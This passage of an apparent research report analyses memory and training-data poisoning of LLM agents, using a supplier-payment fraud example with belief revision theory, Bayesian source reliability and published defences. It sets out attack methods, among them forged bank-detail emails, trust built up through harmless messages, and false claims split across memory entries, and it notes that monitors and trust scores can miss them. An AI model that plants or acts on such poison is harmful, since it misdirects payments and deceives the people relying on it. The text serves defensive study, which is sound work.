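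The method has to identify likely poisoned examples before it can estimate the trigger, and in the tests 10 per cent of the examples outside the attacker's chosen category contained the trigger. A few hundred documents in a huge pretraining collection would be much harder to find. The researchers tested only models that sort text into categories, not agents that write or act. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that another technique, targeted latent adversarial training, improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, but this too was shown only for the models tested.

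Retraining on clean data is the most reliable remedy, but it requires the original data, a way to identify all the poison in it, and enough computing power. Even the small models in Hu and colleagues' experiments were trained on 100 billion tokens. Commercial models are far larger, and a company that uses someone else's model usually has neither the training data nor the means to train a replacement.

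The company in the supplier story can recover more easily because the false documents entered during its own fine-tuning. If it kept a clean copy of the model from before that stage, it can go back to that copy and redo only the fine-tuning, leaving out the false documents. The old model then serves much the same purpose as a memory snapshot.

### When poisoned memory becomes training data

Developers sometimes fine-tune models on records of earlier work, including agents' logs and users' ratings. A false claim in those records can then enter the model's weights, where deleting the original note won't remove it.

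Researchers have demonstrated parts of this process. Boisvert and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on an agent's recorded actions can pass a harmful action on to a new model. User feedback can also carry poison into the weights, as happened with the two models that acquired backdoors from poisoned preference data. In both cases, the poison was in the training records. None of these experiments saved a false claim in an agent's memory store, let the agent act on it, and then trained a new model on the results.

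This could plausibly happen. Each payment to the thief might leave a log entry showing a request, an account number and a completed task. If the log omits the note and the email that led to it, a person selecting training data would see only a successful payment. A user who hadn't noticed the theft might also have rated the task highly.

The likelihood that a model will learn the claim depends partly on the number of examples. A weekly payment would produce about 50 a year. That many examples were barely enough to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, and the agents in the SilentCall experiments needed at least 750. One company's log might therefore contain too few. A provider that trained on logs from many customers could collect more if the thief had poisoned many of their assistants.

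Poison could also move the other way, from a model's weights into its memory, although this too is an inference. A model with the thief's account number in its weights might write that number into its notes while doing ordinary work. An investigator who found the note could easily mistake it for the source, delete it and stop looking, and the model could then write it again. She should therefore repeat the original request with the store switched off even after finding a false note. She also needs to find out whether anyone has trained models on the store or its logs and, if so, check every one of those models.

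## What belief revision theory says about untrusted information

Belief revision theory addresses how the assistant should decide, when the thief's email arrives, whether to change what it believes about the supplier. The best-known form of the theory requires the assistant to believe the email. Later versions allow the assistant to reject it, but they differ on what that decision should depend on.

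The best-known form of belief revision theory is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. In *On the logic of theory change* (1985), they studied how to remove a claim from a body of beliefs and how to add one that conflicts with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM and the work that grew out of it still form the core of the field.

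### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that is logically closed, meaning that it contains everything that follows from it. This is written K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all consequences of K. No real reasoner works out every consequence of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as what a reasoner is committed to believing.

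Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing:

K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p})

Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest. Revision, written K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent. The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two operations:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The sign ¬ means "not". The reasoner first gives up any belief that p is false, then adds p.

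In the supplier story, let a be the claim that the supplier's account is the one on file, n the claim that it is the thief's account, and r the claim that the supplier has only one account. The assistant believes a and r, which together imply ¬n. To add n, it has to give up a or r, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

In AGM, when beliefs conflict, the least entrenched are given up first. An entrenchment ordering ranks them, with p ≤ q meaning that p is no more entrenched than q. Gärdenfors proposed that the ordering should reflect how useful a belief is in inquiry, so a scientist would give up a single observation before a law of nature. A general rule about accounts is probably more entrenched than one account number. The assistant therefore gives up a, keeps r and adds n, and its beliefs now imply that this month's invoice should be paid to the thief.

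If p implies q, the ordering can't rank p as more entrenched than q, because nobody can consistently give up q and keep p. Only logical truths may hold the top rank, so every other belief is open to revision. But Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain such an ordering from users, data or experts.

AGM revision satisfies six basic conditions, called postulates:

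| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The new set contains everything that follows from it |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The reasoner believes the new information |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The reasoner adds only the new information and what follows from it and the old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the new information contradicts nothing, the reasoner gives up nothing |
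| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | The new beliefs conflict only if the new information contradicts itself |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the information makes no difference |

Two supplementary postulates cover information with two parts, p and q. If q is compatible with the result of revising by p, then revising by "p and q" must give the same beliefs as revising by p and then adding q.

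### Why success suits a trusted informant

The success postulate works well when the informant is reliable and knows more than the reasoner. If the finance department maintains the list of suppliers' accounts, the latest entry should replace whatever the assistant believed before. The postulate also makes mistakes easy to correct, because anyone who notices one can fix it by telling the assistant the truth.

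It gives a hostile informant the same power, so the thief can make the assistant believe any consistent claim and discard whatever beliefs conflict with it. The other postulates don't prevent this, because they only limit what else changes and keep the result consistent. Consistent beliefs can still be false, and the thief's account number is consistent with the rule that a supplier has one account. If the finance department then corrects the number, the assistant will accept the correction, but the thief can reverse it by writing again.

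AGM also omits information that would help the assistant tell the two informants apart. Camargo (2026) notes in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that the revised beliefs include p and its consequences, but not the statement that somebody told the reasoner p. An assistant that recorded "an email gave this account number" would hold a true belief even if the number was false.

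A defender of the Success postulate could reply that p stands for information the reasoner has already decided to accept. The postulate is harmless on that reading, but the reasoner has to decide whom to trust before the theory applies, and that decision is most of the problem for an agent that reads strangers' email.

### Letting the reasoner refuse

*A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision* (Hansson, 1999) covers theories in which new information gets no priority for being new. The reasoner may reject it and keep its old beliefs.

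Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, developed one such theory in detail. They put the claims that the reasoner is willing to accept into a credible set, C, and define a new operation:

K ∘ p = K ∗ p if p is in C

K ∘ p = K otherwise

The reasoner applies ordinary revision if a claim is credible and otherwise changes nothing. One way to define C is to choose some core beliefs and count a claim as credible unless those beliefs imply that it is false. If a and r are core beliefs, they rule out n, and the thief's email has no effect. A closely related method drops the condition that only logical truths can have the top rank of entrenchment. The reasoner then rejects any claim that contradicts a top-ranked belief.

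Core beliefs protect the assistant only if they conflict with the email. If the supplier is new and has no account on file, n contradicts nothing the assistant believes, so the vacuity postulate requires the assistant to accept it. Hansson and colleagues prove that a credibility-limited rule satisfies vacuity exactly when C contains every claim consistent with the reasoner's beliefs. A company that wants its assistant to refuse unverified account numbers for new suppliers therefore has to give up vacuity as well as success.

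Another limitation is that C contains claims without their sources. The assistant would therefore treat the same account number the same way whether it came from the thief or the finance department. To treat them differently, it would need a separate credible set for each source.

Refusing a claim outright can also be too strong. Garapa (2022), in *Two level credibility-limited revisions*, adds a middle level. When the reasoner receives a claim at this level, it stops believing that the claim is false but doesn't start believing that it is true. In symbols, the result is K ÷ ¬p. After the thief's email, the assistant would no longer be sure of the account on file and would not accept the new one, so it would have to ask somebody before paying. That prevents the theft, but it also lets a stranger delay a payment by sending one email.

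### Trust as a step before revision

A source may be reliable on one subject but not on another. *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* (Booth and Hunter, 2018) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that she has a throat infection and that the jewel in her necklace is not a diamond. The patient has good reason to believe the diagnosis but little reason to believe the remark about the jewel.

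Booth and Hunter represent this kind of trust by sorting the possible states of the world into groups. The patient trusts the doctor to tell which group is the real one, but not to distinguish between states within a group. Here there are four states, because she may be sick or well and the jewel may be real or fake. She puts the two "sick" states in one group and the two "well" states in the other. Before revising, she widens the doctor's report to cover every state in any group that it touches:

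Π[φ] = all the states that share a group with a state in which φ is true

The report φ, "you are sick and the jewel is fake", fits only one state. Widening it adds the state in which she is sick and the jewel is real. She then adopts the more plausible of the two. Since she already thought the jewel was real, she concludes that she is sick and owns a diamond.

If all the states are in one group, the source can't change the reasoner's beliefs. If every state has its own group, the result is ordinary AGM revision. An assistant could therefore put all possible account numbers into one group for unknown senders and into separate groups for the finance department.

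Booth and Hunter's method assumes that every report carries the name of the agent that made it, and provenance laundering removes that information. Their model also concerns expertise more than honesty, and they leave deception largely to future work. Because every supplier is an expert on its own bank account, a thief who convincingly impersonates a supplier would receive the full trust given to the supplier.

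Even with correct labels, a source can sometimes get a claim believed by adding another claim to it. Booth and Hunter describe a lamp that shines brightly with two good batteries, dimly with one and not at all with none. You supply one battery, which you believe works, and an adversary supplies the other. You trust the adversary only to tell bright from dim from dark. If he reports that his battery works, you shouldn't believe him, because he may have seen a dim light that came from yours. If he reports that both batteries work, only a bright light fits his report, so you believe him, including about his own battery. Booth and Hunter see nothing wrong with this, since trusting somebody to draw a distinction means accepting what follows from it, but a hostile sender may be able to exploit it.

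An explanation can have a similar effect. In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026), Booth and Varzinczak give the example of someone who hears that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles. They may withhold judgment at first, then accept the claim when they learn that the King visited a local school that day. Honest suppliers give explanations like this, but a thief can invent one too, such as a notice that the supplier's old bank has closed.

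Hansson and colleagues consider a condition that would block one form of this trick. It requires everything that follows from a credible claim to be credible too. Under this condition, "The supplier has a new account and its old bank has closed" can't be credible unless "The supplier has a new account" is credible by itself. Booth and Varzinczak drop the condition so that an explanation can make a claim credible that wouldn't be credible by itself. An agent's designer faces the same choice. For bank details the stricter rule seems better, because a false explanation could do serious harm and a phone call can confirm a true one.

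### The supplier's email under each rule

A company also needs its assistant to respond properly when a supplier really does change banks. The table compares the thief's email with an honest one, assuming the two look alike and the supplier already has an account on file.

| Rule | Account believed after the thief's email | Account believed after an honest email |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary revision, with success | Thief's | New, correct |
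| Credibility limit, with the account on file as a core belief | On file, correct | On file, out of date |
| Two-level limit, with account changes at the middle level | None | None |
| Trust-sensitive revision, sender not trusted about accounts | On file, correct | On file, out of date |
| Trust-sensitive revision, sender taken to be the supplier | Thief's | New, correct |

No rule can give the correct account in both cases, because the assistant receives the same information in each. The two-level limit at least leaves the assistant aware that it doesn't know, while the other rules produce a definite answer that is wrong in one case. Only evidence from outside the email can distinguish the two cases.

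### Belief bases

A closed set of beliefs does not distinguish what a reasoner was told from what it worked out. A belief base is the finite set of claims a reasoner holds explicitly, and the reasoner's other beliefs follow from them. An agent's memory store is much more like a belief base than a closed set.

Two reasoners can believe the same things and still respond differently to a correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people's beliefs about a vote in parliament. In the supplier story, suppose two assistants both believe that the supplier uses the thief's account and that the March invoice should be paid there. One has saved the account number and a rule for paying invoices, and works out from these where the March payment should go. The other has saved the account number and the instruction to pay the March invoice to that account as separate notes.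 When both learn that the account number is false, the first assistant also stops believing that the March payment should go to the thief's account, but the second still has the instruction to send it there.

Belief bases also avoid an odd result of AGM contraction. One of its postulates, recovery, says that removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything the reasoner believed before:

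K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a woman reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Under recovery, she would have to believe again that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, although her only source for this was the novel.

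Recovery could bring back poisoned beliefs in the same way. Suppose the assistant learned from the thief's email that the supplier had changed banks and had a new account number, which the email gave. When someone exposes the email as fraudulent, the assistant gives up the belief that the supplier has changed banks, and the account number goes with it. A month later, the supplier really does change banks, and the finance department says so without giving the new number. Under recovery, the thief's number would return. With a belief base, it would not, because the assistant has deleted the number and nothing else in the base implies it.

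A base can also hold contradictory claims without containing every sentence. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so the only inconsistent closed set is the one that contains every sentence. A memory store with two account numbers for one supplier has a far more limited problem. Hansson's semi-revision makes use of this by having the reasoner add the new claim to the base, then restore consistency by dropping either the new claim or the old ones that conflict with it, depending on which matter less. *Credibility-Limited Base Revision* applies credibility limits to bases too. An agent that edits its memory every day needs a theory of repeated changes of belief, and Hansson argued in *In defense of base contraction* (1992) that bases could provide one, which closed sets had not yet done satisfactorily.

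### Whether beliefs must keep their reasons

A belief base records which claims a reasoner holds, but not why it holds them. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) contrasts two views about whether the reasons matter. On the foundations view, a reasoner should hold a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for it, and should drop the belief when the reason no longer holds. On the coherence view, a belief's origin doesn't matter. *Justifications versus Coherence Models* (2007) quotes a passage from Gärdenfors's 1992 volume, according to which the reasoner should judge a belief by how well it fits with the others it accepts.

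The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended the coherence view in 1986. People usually can't remember why they came to believe something, and he argued they shouldn't try, because doing so would clutter their minds with information they don't need. If they had to drop every belief whose reasons they had forgotten, they would lose most of what they know. Harman concluded that people should give up a belief only when they come to think their reasons for it were bad.

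Harman's argument is persuasive for people but weaker for software. A memory store can easily keep the sender and date of an email, and in the 1970s Doyle designed programs called truth maintenance systems that recorded the reasons for each belief. Clutter is still a problem when the agent reads its memory, because a long history attached to every entry would fill the context. The agent can avoid most of this clutter by keeping the full history in the store and reading it only when a claim is disputed or a payment depends on the claim.

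Forgetting the reasons for a belief is also more dangerous when someone is trying to deceive the reasoner. It is usually sensible to keep beliefs whose source has been forgotten, because most of them came from honest sources. But a thief chooses a claim to fit with the reasoner's other beliefs, so the fit is no evidence that the claim is true. Harman's exception, which is to drop a belief after concluding that the reasons for it were bad, doesn't help much. If the company warns the assistant that an email was forged, the assistant can't apply the exception unless it knows which of its notes came from that email.

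### Where each kind of poisoning does its damage

*Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief* (Rott, 1999) distinguishes a reasoner's beliefs from its strategies for changing them, because two people with the same beliefs can change them differently when they learn something new. This distinction suggests an analogy with the two kinds of poisoning, though the analogy is an interpretation, not a theorem about language models. In this analogy, memory poisoning corrupts the belief base, while training data poisoning can also corrupt the entrenchment ordering or the revision rule, which determine how the agent responds to evidence.

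Suppose the assistant believes n, and the finance department truthfully tells it c, "the supplier's account is the one on file and not the thief's". If n came from a poisoned memory and the agent's rule is sound, then c is credible, and revising by c removes n. Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revision include a condition that makes the repair complete:

If q implies ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q

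If p is n and q is c, the assistant ends up with the same beliefs it would have had if the thief's email had never arrived. The condition applies when the correction comes immediately after the false claim. If the assistant has made payments and saved notes in between, some of those may remain after the correction.

Now suppose that poisoned training has made n more entrenched than r, the belief that the supplier has only one account. When given sound evidence for a, that the account on file belongs to the supplier, the assistant accepts a but avoids a contradiction by giving up r instead of n. It now believes that the supplier has two accounts and may keep paying the thief. The model that invented a rebranding to defend a false claim about Apple's founding behaved rather like this. It accepted the contrary evidence and changed something else to accommodate it.

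Under the success postulate, the finance department could still remove n by denying it explicitly, as c does. But an agent that has to withstand hostile email can't follow that postulate. If it uses a credibility limit and the poisoned training has made n a core belief, then c is incredible, and

K ∘ c = K

Repeating c or giving better evidence for it makes no difference, because under the rule the agent rejects c before weighing any evidence. The rule now stops the finance department from correcting the thief's account number, just as it would have stopped the thief from replacing a true one. To repair the agent, somebody has to change the rule from outside, for example by restoring a clean copy of the model.

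This kind of damage can exist without any false belief. According to the encyclopedia, a change in entrenchment can alter how a reasoner responds to later information without changing its present beliefs. A model could therefore give the right account for every supplier until it received a message from a sender it had learned to believe too easily.

### How well the analogy holds

The tests of belief depth broadly support the analogy, since false facts from training survived challenges better than false facts from a prompt. But a search result could still weaken a false fact from training, so evidence can sometimes counter a claim learned through poisoned training.

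Part of the explanation may be that weights hold plain facts as well as ways of judging them. If the fine-tuning documents only gave the wrong account number, the model may have learned one false fact but still handle evidence soundly. Training data poisoning has then corrupted something like the belief base, and a signed contract in the context may be enough to correct the answer. But the weights stay the same, so the false number can return in the next session unless the agent saves the correction and retrieves it.

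Memory can hold rules as well as facts. A saved routine that takes account numbers from the latest email changes how the assistant handles new evidence, and so does a note that a certain company is a trusted source. Once such an entry is in use, the assistant may replace a correct number from the finance department as soon as the thief sends another email. Whether evidence can repair the damage therefore depends more on whether the poison is a fact or a rule than on whether it is in memory or in the weights. Its location still matters for removing it.

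Language models are also far from the ideal reasoner AGM describes. The model that both used and rejected an inverse cube law of gravity would be committed to believing everything if its beliefs were closed under logical consequence. Models don't draw all the consequences of what they have learned, and their answers can depend on wording, which violates AGM's requirement that logically equivalent inputs be treated alike (extensionality). A belief base describes models better because it can contain contradictions, but it still assumes a list of separate claims, which nobody can read out of a model's weights.

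Camargo argues that AGM describes rational revision, so a reasoner that breaks its postulates is irrational and doesn't refute the theory. This makes AGM usable as a standard for agents, but not as a prediction of what they will do. The standard is also limited, because it requires beliefs to be consistent but not true. In *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change*, Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny (2026) investigate the separate question of whether repeated changes of belief lead a reasoner towards the truth.

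Training itself can also be treated as a long series of belief changes. PulseAugur's *Machine learning models mapped to belief change theory* summarises work by Theofanis Aravanis that draws this parallel for neural networks. On this view, each training document is a piece of new information, and training comes close to following the success postulate. That fits with how readily models absorbed plausible false claims in training, whatever the source and often despite explicit warnings. Nothing in this process serves as the credible set unless the developer filters the data first.

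An investigator who suspects that training has corrupted how a model judges evidence can't look up the model's entrenchment ordering, which ranks its beliefs by how strongly it resists giving them up. She can estimate part of it by giving the model contrary evidence of different strengths, such as an accountant's objection, a bank letter and a signed contract, and recording which beliefs it gives up each time. She should also include false evidence against true claims, because otherwise a model that drops any belief when challenged would pass the test, even though it would also accept a thief's false claims.

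## How much weight to give a claim whose source cannot be verified

Credibility-limited rules let an agent accept a claim, reject it or suspend judgment. An agent that uses probabilities can also hold claims with different degrees of confidence, so an unverified email can be enough to justify a phone call but not a payment.

Let H be the claim that the supplier now uses the account in the email, and E the arrival of that email. Bayes' rule gives the odds on H once the email has arrived:

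P(H | E) / P(¬H | E) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)]

P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. The first ratio on the right is the odds on the claim before the email arrived. The second, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the email if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. It measures the source's reliability, meaning how strongly the sender's assertions depend on the truth. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds on the claim unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

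Suppose the assistant's prior probability that the supplier has changed banks is 0.02. An email like this would arrive with probability 0.9 if the supplier had changed banks, and 0.01 if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 90, so the odds rise from about 0.02 to 1.84, or a probability of about 0.65. The email is strong evidence, but there is still about a one in three chance that the claim is false.

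The figure of 0.01 is the hardest to estimate because thieves can change it. If they began sending such emails about one supplier in twenty, the probability would be 0.05 and the assistant's belief should reach only 0.27. An estimate based on last year's fraud records would be too low when a new wave of attacks began.

### How sure the assistant must be before it pays

Suppose a payment to the wrong account costs the company 50,000, and waiting to check makes the payment late, which costs 500. If p is the probability that the new account is correct, paying at once is cheaper on average only if

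(1 − p) × 50,000 < 500

so p must be above 0.99. At 0.65, paying at once has an expected cost of about 17,600, and the assistant should wait. For one email to be enough, false emails of this kind would have to reach fewer than about one in 5,400 suppliers that hadn't changed banks.

A phone call can provide the missing evidence. Suppose the company calls a number it already had on file, and the person who answers would confirm a real change with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.005. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 190 and raises the belief that the change is real from 0.65 to 0.997. The company has to use a number it already had, because the thief would answer any number given in the email.

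Other actions need less confidence. At 0.65, the assistant can reasonably tell an accountant about the email, since a mistake would waste only a few minutes. If the memory store records the claim as simply true, the assistant can no longer tell which actions the claim is reliable enough to support.

### Copies are not new evidence

Suppose a colleague forwards the same email to the assistant. If the assistant treats the forwarded copy as a second piece of evidence with a ratio of 90, its belief rises to 0.994 and it pays the thief.

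The correct ratio for a second message takes the first into account:

P(E₂ | E₁, H) / P(E₂ | E₁, ¬H)

Once the first email has arrived, a colleague is equally likely to forward it whether or not its claim is true, so the ratio is 1 and the belief should stay at 0.65. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, similarly define two reports as independent if, once you know whether the claim is true, receiving one doesn't change the chance of receiving the other.

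An agent's memory also fills with copies of the same claim, such as the assistant's record of its first payment to the thief. To count these copies as one piece of evidence, the system has to trace each entry to its origin, so every entry needs a record of its source. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a related mistake in chains of agents, where an approving agent treats an earlier agent's reported confidence as independent validation. If the office assistant tells the payments agent that it is 95 per cent sure, the payments agent has learned nothing beyond what was in the email.

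Language models are bad at discounting repeated claims. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about invented people, places and organisations, each attributed to an invented source. Most models favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But when the social media user's table was shown twice, every model switched to that user's version, even though the second copy came from the same source.

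The models were reacting to repeated text more than to the number of sources. Attributing one table to each of two social media users moved the models' preferences by an average of 34 percentage points. Naming both users above a single table moved them by only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent. Using a program to remove copies before the model reads them may be simpler, but Schuster and colleagues caution that copies are harder to identify in real collections than in their tables.

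### Learning a source's reliability from what it says

If the assistant knows nothing about a sender, it could try to judge the sender by the messages themselves. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two models of how to do this. In the one by Bovens and Hartmann, a source is either fully reliable or a randomiser, which asserts the claim with a fixed probability a whether or not it is true. Let h be the prior probability of the claim and r the prior probability that the source is reliable. When the source asserts the claim, the agent updates both:

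P(claim is true | report) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

P(source is reliable | report) = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Suppose a stranger reports the change of bank, with r and a both at 0.5 and h at 0.02. Belief in the claim rises only to 0.06, while trust in the stranger falls from 0.5 to 0.04, because an unlikely claim is more likely to come from a randomiser than from a reliable source. Experiments by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch suggest that people revise their trust in a similar way.

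Under the same formula, a thief can build up trust by first sending true messages on other subjects, such as a public holiday or a delivery the company already expects. If the assistant already considers each message 95 per cent likely to be true, each one multiplies the odds that he is reliable by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The table shows what happens if he then sends the false account number.

| Harmless messages sent first | Trust in the sender | Belief in the new account |
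|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.96 |
| 13 | 0.9998 | 0.994 |

Thirteen harmless messages are enough for a thief to get the payment. The calculation is wrong because it assumes that an unreliable source answers at random, but a thief tells the truth whenever it helps him. He is as likely as an honest supplier to mention a public holiday, so a message about one doesn't help to tell them apart.

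The same assumption makes repetition look informative. Bovens and Hartmann ask whether a second favourable report is worth more from the same instrument or from an independent one. The independent instrument is better if

(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1/2

A repeated favourable report from the same instrument can be worth more if an unreliable instrument would report at random and seldom favourably, because it would then be unlikely to give two favourable reports. But a thief will give the same false account number whenever asked, so his consistency is no evidence of reliability.

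The other model, by Olsson, allows for sources that are worse than random. If M is the agent's average estimate of how often the source is right, then

P(claim is true | report) = Mh / (Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h))

When M is below 0.5, the agent believes a claim less after the source asserts it. In theory, an agent using this model could identify a habitual liar and believe the opposite of what the liar says.

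Merdes and colleagues gave simulated agents ten reports from one source about one claim, and varied how reliable the source was and how often such claims were true. All the agents began with a trust in the source of about two thirds. Agents that updated their trust using either model were hardly more accurate than an agent that never changed it, and none of them coped with a consistent liar. Because they began by mildly trusting the liar, its consistent reports made them more confident in the lie. Telling the agents how often such claims were true helped those using Olsson's model recognise some liars, but large errors remained in many cases.

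An agent that updates its trust after every message may also reach a different conclusion if the same messages arrive in another order, and a sender controls the order of his own messages.

Merdes and colleagues contrast this approach with outcome-based trust, in which the agent compares a source's earlier reports with what turned out to be true. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) applies outcome-based trust to groups of agents. The system first scores each agent on ten questions with known answers, then updates the scores using a randomly chosen 20 per cent of later questions, so an attacker can't predict which of its answers will affect its score.

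Random checks catch a source that lies often, but not one that stays honest until a single lie would gain it enough. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) examines this strategy in websites that give a coding agent real help, then use its trust to get it to take a harmful action. Limiting trust to the subject on which the source earned it, as Booth and Hunter's model allows, partly addresses this. A sender's accurate messages about deliveries would then be no reason to trust its messages about bank details.

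### Scores based on behaviour

Some memory systems turn an agent's record into a trust score. In Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, each agent that writes to a shared memory store has a score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks it from writing or deleting when its score falls below 0.3. Verified recalls and consistent writes raise the score. Contradictory writes, flagged content and sudden bursts of activity lower it. Each signal changes the score by

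δ / (1 + 0.01n)

where δ is the size of the signal and n is the number of signals the agent has already produced. A contradictory write has a δ of −0.02.

Bhardwaj tested agents over 200 synthetic operations each. Those that behaved well throughout ended with a trust score of about 0.95, and one that poisoned the store throughout ended at 0.05. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then began injecting contradictory content fell from 0.90 to 0.25, low enough to be blocked. These tests used a different formula, based on a running estimate of the share of good operations.

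The score may fall too late to stop the thief, who needs only one entry. Under the formula above, an agent with 100 earlier signals and a score of 0.9 could make about 70 contradictory writes before reaching 0.3, if nothing else lowered its score. With 1,000 earlier signals, it could make about 385, because each new signal counts for less as n grows. A long good record therefore lets an attacker make more contradictory writes before the score drops that far.

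The score also rates the agent that wrote the entry, not whoever supplied the information. If the office assistant has an excellent record, a note it saves from the thief's email will get a high score. Reputation can also spread through recommendations. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes attackers who compromise an agent with a low reputation and use it to influence a highly rated one, whose advice users then accept.

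### Scores based on content

A system can instead score the text of each proposed entry. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, using an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The attacks were designed to make the agent look up one patient's data under another patient's number. A language model judged each proposed entry, and further checks looked for dangerous code and known patterns of poisoning. Together these gave each entry a score from 0 to 1.

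The outcome depended on which model scored the entries. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, which left the store empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries and gave all 82 a perfect score of 1.0, including 54 that were poisoned. Raising the threshold could not have separated the poisoned entries from the honest ones it accepted, because they had the same score. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues concluded that the defence worked as a "confidence filter" and let well-phrased attacks through.

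Content scoring also assesses entries one at a time. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called *MemPoison*, which is separate from the attack of the same name by Wang and colleagues. Some of the benchmark's 1,227 cases split a false claim across several entries that are each harmless alone. Others use an entry that does harm only when a later task mentions a particular subject. Checks made when entries were written to memory stopped directly harmful ones fairly well but failed much more often on these two kinds. To split a claim, an attacker could plant one note saying that a partner firm now handles the supplier's billing and another, weeks later, giving the partner's account number. Neither note would contradict the supplier's account on file.

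### When probabilities in memory help

In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) tested whether storing beliefs as probabilities improves an agent's memory. His system, Nous, keeps a probability for each possible value of an attribute, such as a person's employer, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. On 385 questions about long conversations, a simpler version that always kept the newest value did about as well. A language model judged 72 per cent of the simpler version's answers correct, compared with 70 per cent for the Bayesian version.

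The conversations contained few contradictions, and Nous gave every statement the same reliability. Under those conditions, Bayes' rule mostly selects whichever value is recent or frequent. Singh then built short synthetic sequences of conflicting reports. With equal reliabilities, the Bayesian method found the current value in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent for keeping the newest report. When he supplied each report's true reliability, the Bayesian method reached 100 per cent, while keeping the newest report stayed at 74 per cent.

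A real agent doesn't know the true reliabilities, so Singh had a language model estimate them from the wording. Definite statements scored 0.95 on average and hedged ones 0.23. He tested this on 60 scenarios in which people made conflicting statements about a fact. In the four realistic types of scenario, Nous was right every time, compared with 67 per cent for keeping the newest value and 90 per cent for a language model that read all the statements. But Singh had written these scenarios so that confident speakers were usually right. Nous was never right in a fifth type, where the true statement was hedged and the false one sounded certain.

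A thief can make every case like the fifth. When Singh wrote false claims in an authoritative style, they received an average reliability of 0.96, whereas hedged versions received 0.25. Rating the authoritative versions higher is a mistake because anyone can write confidently. A thief is about as likely to sound confident as an honest supplier, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a confident tone from an unknown sender should add almost no weight to a claim.

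### Capping trust by provenance

Singh's remedy is to set an upper limit on trust according to the channel through which a claim arrived:

r = min(provenance, content)

Here r is the reliability that goes into Bayes' rule. Hedged wording can lower it, but confident wording can't raise it above the channel's limit. If scraped web pages have a limit of 0.2, a page that sounds completely certain still gets an r of 0.2.

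Singh tested the rule against false reports. Four trusted reports first established the true value, and then an attacker sent between 1 and 50 reports of a false one through a channel with a limit of 0.2. The attack counted as a success if the memory ended up favouring the false value. He ran 400 trials for each combination.

| Memory rule | 1 false report (%) | 3 (%) | 10 (%) | 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
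| Keep the newest value | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep everything and follow the majority | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Bayes' rule, trust from wording | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bayes' rule, trust capped by provenance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Singh gave the attacker's channel the same trust as the others, the attack succeeded every time. The protection therefore came from the cap, not from Bayes' rule alone.

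The cap failed under provenance laundering, in which a trusted tool reads the attacker's text and passes it on. The claim then arrived with the tool's high limit, and the attack succeeded in every trial. The attack failed again when the claim kept the low limit of its original source. Keeping that limit requires taint tracking, which means carrying a mark of untrusted origin through every summary and tool. Singh simulated the effect of taint tracking but did not build a tracker, and he considers building one the hard part of the defence.

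The cap also blocks honest corrections. When true corrections arrived through a channel capped at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 per cent on average. Accuracy was 88 per cent where conflicting reports were rare and 21 per cent where false ones were common.

All these tests were synthetic, and Singh assigned the trust limits by hand. A small demonstration with a coding assistant showed the same pattern, but it covered only one repository. The results show how the rule behaves when the limits are right, but not whether a deployed system could set them correctly.

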